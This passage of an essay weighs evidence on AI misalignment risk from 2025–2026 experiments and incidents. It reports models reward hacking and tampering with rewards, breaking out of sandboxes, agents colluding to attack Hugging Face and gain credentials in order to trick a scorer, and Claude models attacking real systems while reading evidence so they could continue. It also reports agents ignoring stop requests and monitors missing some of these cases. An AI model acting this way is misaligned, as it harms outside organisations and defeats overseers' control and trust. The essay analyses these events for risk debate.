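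So a sceptic can't cite the superforecasters to keep unaligned AGI off a list that includes asteroids, because their median of 0.38% is higher still. The sceptic would have to argue that their estimate is several hundred times too high, or agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that it isn't worth much. If it isn't worth much, the sceptic can't use the forecasts to exclude AI either, and whether AI belongs on the list has to depend on the arguments and on how AI systems behave.

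## What experiments and incidents with present systems show

Nobody can test whether unaligned AGI would ruin humanity's future without building one. But the theoretical argument depends on three claims that researchers can partly check using the AI systems of 2025 and 2026: that AI systems acquire aims their developers didn't intend, that they act on those aims against instructions, and that they could gain lasting control over humanity. There is now good evidence that present systems acquire unintended aims and sometimes act on them, but very little about whether any AI could keep control of the world.

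### Unintended aims

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually automated, rewards success. The model may learn to get rewards without doing the task as its designers intended, as the imaginary robot vacuum cleaner did. This is called reward hacking. OpenAI compares it with image software that seemed to recognise disease in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

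A model that learns to cheat on coding exercises may also start to misbehave in other ways. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which researchers gave a model hints on how to cheat, then trained it on some of the company's real coding exercises. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research.

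An obvious criticism is that the researchers had told the model how to cheat. The wider misbehaviour also disappeared when they presented cheating as acceptable during training, even though the model still learned to cheat. This makes some sense, since people who bluff at poker don't usually become liars elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which researchers trained a model on 80 of the company's real training environments, all vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations, tampered with its own rewards and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The model did nothing as bad before this training, and neither did several models that Anthropic had released to the public.

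The researchers chose those environments because they were flawed, so the experiment shows what can go wrong in training, not how often it does. But ordinary training has the same kind of flaw. When Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks. In February it had also undone three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, a habit no one had tried to teach it.

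The notes to the reviewer seem to reflect a bad habit rather than an aim. That explanation is less convincing for the model trained on the 80 environments, which pursued high scores by many different means in situations unlike its training.

### Disobedience in simulations

In a September 2026 alignment assessment, Anthropic gave its models software tasks that were unrelated to hacking but impossible to finish without probing or breaking the boundary of the sandbox, the isolated environment the model worked in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a separate hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

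Critics can reasonably say that impossible tasks in fake environments are a poor guide to normal behaviour. In the hacking exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their willingness to do harm in a simulation doesn't show that they would do it in a real system.

Models that recognise a test may also behave better than usual, which Anthropic expects to make auditing harder as models improve. So a simulation might exaggerate the danger or hide it, and researchers often can't tell which. The incidents of 2026 are so informative because the models attacked real systems.

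### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with some of their usual safeguards turned off. It ran copies of the models as agents on separate tasks and intended to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no human had told them to. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

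The agents had mostly been stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test and had no malicious intent. Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than a thousand transcripts. They concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many agents already had the right answers but believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI discovered that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did nothing to improve their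 scores.

This is fairly strong evidence that AI systems will knowingly overstep their limits. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their task, and that more than 90% of the 533 active during its main phase joined in anyway. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized."

The incident also bears on instrumental convergence. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the other agents. This is roughly what the thesis predicts, though Gallow may be right that it doesn't follow from decision theory alone. But the agents sought access to computers to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they wanted power over people. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary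 of the investigation, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans; most of their deception was aimed at the scorer.

OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, Fortune reported in August. It could also redact their report, though they say they disclosed any important redactions. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or the events of the following week, when agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation of this kind should answer questions such as whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. OpenAI has partly answered the question about training, reporting that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a run that contributed to the main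 model involved.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found four cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, all during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | What Anthropic concluded |
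| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Ignored strong evidence that the systems were real |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | Misread the evidence in a way that let it continue |
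| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

Anthropic first said, in July, that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, it withdrew this explanation as too strong. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

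Opus 4.7 is a weaker example of disobedience because its instructions didn't say which systems it could attack, and it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Anthropic found that even in the worst case, the models never pursued any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case in August, which shows that models can take unauthorised actions online without a configuration error. Mythos 5 did so after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

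The four incidents involved seven runs. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, so the rate was roughly one run in 69 million. A low rate of misbehaviour may just reflect a lack of opportunity, and most of the other runs probably never gave the model an opportunity comparable to those in the incidents. When researchers recreated the opportunity in a simulation, they got the 80% figure for Mythos 5.

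The history of Mythos 5 also shows why a developer might release a badly behaved system. Anthropic trained two versions, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for respecting boundaries and accepting failure. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. Carlsmith's argument requires that unaligned systems can look attractive to deploy, and here a fairly safety-conscious company chose the less aligned of two models for ordinary commercial reasons.

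### Repairing known failures

There is also evidence that alignment is getting easier in some respects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten common problems to fix, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and built on whatever worked best.

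The agents reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the models' other abilities. Their methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which experienced human researchers had proposed solutions, the agents' best method beat the best human one after about six hours of work on average. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150.

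If AI systems can fix alignment problems this cheaply, researchers might solve alignment before AGI arrives, or soon enough afterwards to matter. But the method needs a good test for each problem, and nobody has thought to test for some of the worst failures. For example, before the incidents, Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that had no solution and contained signs both that it was real and that it was simulated. Anthropic also says the researchers didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

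*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse outcome, in which developers are confident that a system is aligned when it isn't. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that neither people nor other AIs notice. Using AI to solve alignment also means relying on systems that have some of the faults they are meant to fix. In Chen and colleagues' study, monitors caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to conceal the use of forbidden data.

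### Lasting control

The main evidence on whether AI could take control and keep it is developers' assessments of their own models. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's judgement that Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, posed very low alignment risk. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents. In August it raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its next system card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited increased uncertainty after the incidents.

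These ratings call for caution because a company that sells a model has an interest in calling it safe. They also depend partly on what the models can't do. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 judged the risk very low but not negligible, in part because the model was unreliable on complex tasks. That reason won't apply once a later model is more reliable.

A better-aligned model may still pose a greater risk. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but does 100 times as much damage each time, the expected damage is ten times higher.

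Independent evidence is scarcer. The International AI Safety Report judged, before the summer's incidents, that AI couldn't yet permanently escape human control. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four cases, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

The OpenAI incident is probably the best real test so far, and it doesn't look much like a takeover. The agents got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to stop. When OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, it began shutting down the runs, and it later locked away the main model's weights, the files needed to run it. Nothing suggests that the agents could have stopped this or had planned for it. But they had been active for eleven days since the tests restarted, and Wijk and colleagues think that together they achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't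 have, even over a long run.

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One AI monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. Newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

### From an incident to a catastrophe

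A single incident can show that alignment is unsolved in the practical sense. OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods have failed on systems they built, and Anthropic says that making extremely powerful models robustly aligned is an unsolved problem. But these failures do not show how many people would die if alignment failed in an AGI. That would depend on what the AGI could do and how it was used.

How much damage an unaligned system can do depends on its abilities, what it is connected to and whether people can turn it off. The incidents provide some information about these factors for the models of 2026, but very little for an AGI that could do without human help. Someone could accept all the investigators' findings and still agree with Thorstad that AI will never become powerful enough to overthrow humanity.

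It is equally hard to draw comfort from the fact that no AI has caused a catastrophe yet. Suppose that someone gives a 20% probability to the theory that unaligned AGI would be existentially catastrophic. If the theory is true, today's much weaker systems might have had a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe by now. If it is false, they had no chance. After seeing no catastrophe, the person should revise the 20% to:

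(0.20 × 0.99) ÷ (0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.198

The probability falls only from 20% to 19.8%, because both versions of the theory predicted no catastrophe so far. If present systems were already so capable that the theory gave them a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the absence of one would reduce the 20% to about 11%. So a good safety record becomes more reassuring as systems approach the abilities people worry about, unless they are behaving well only until they are strong enough to win.

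OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, agrees but thinks it might be the last one we get. She could be wrong, and many more small incidents may come before anything worse. But people can't count on that, because the agents in July were easy to understand afterwards. They wrote down what they were doing, and most made little effort to deceive later readers.
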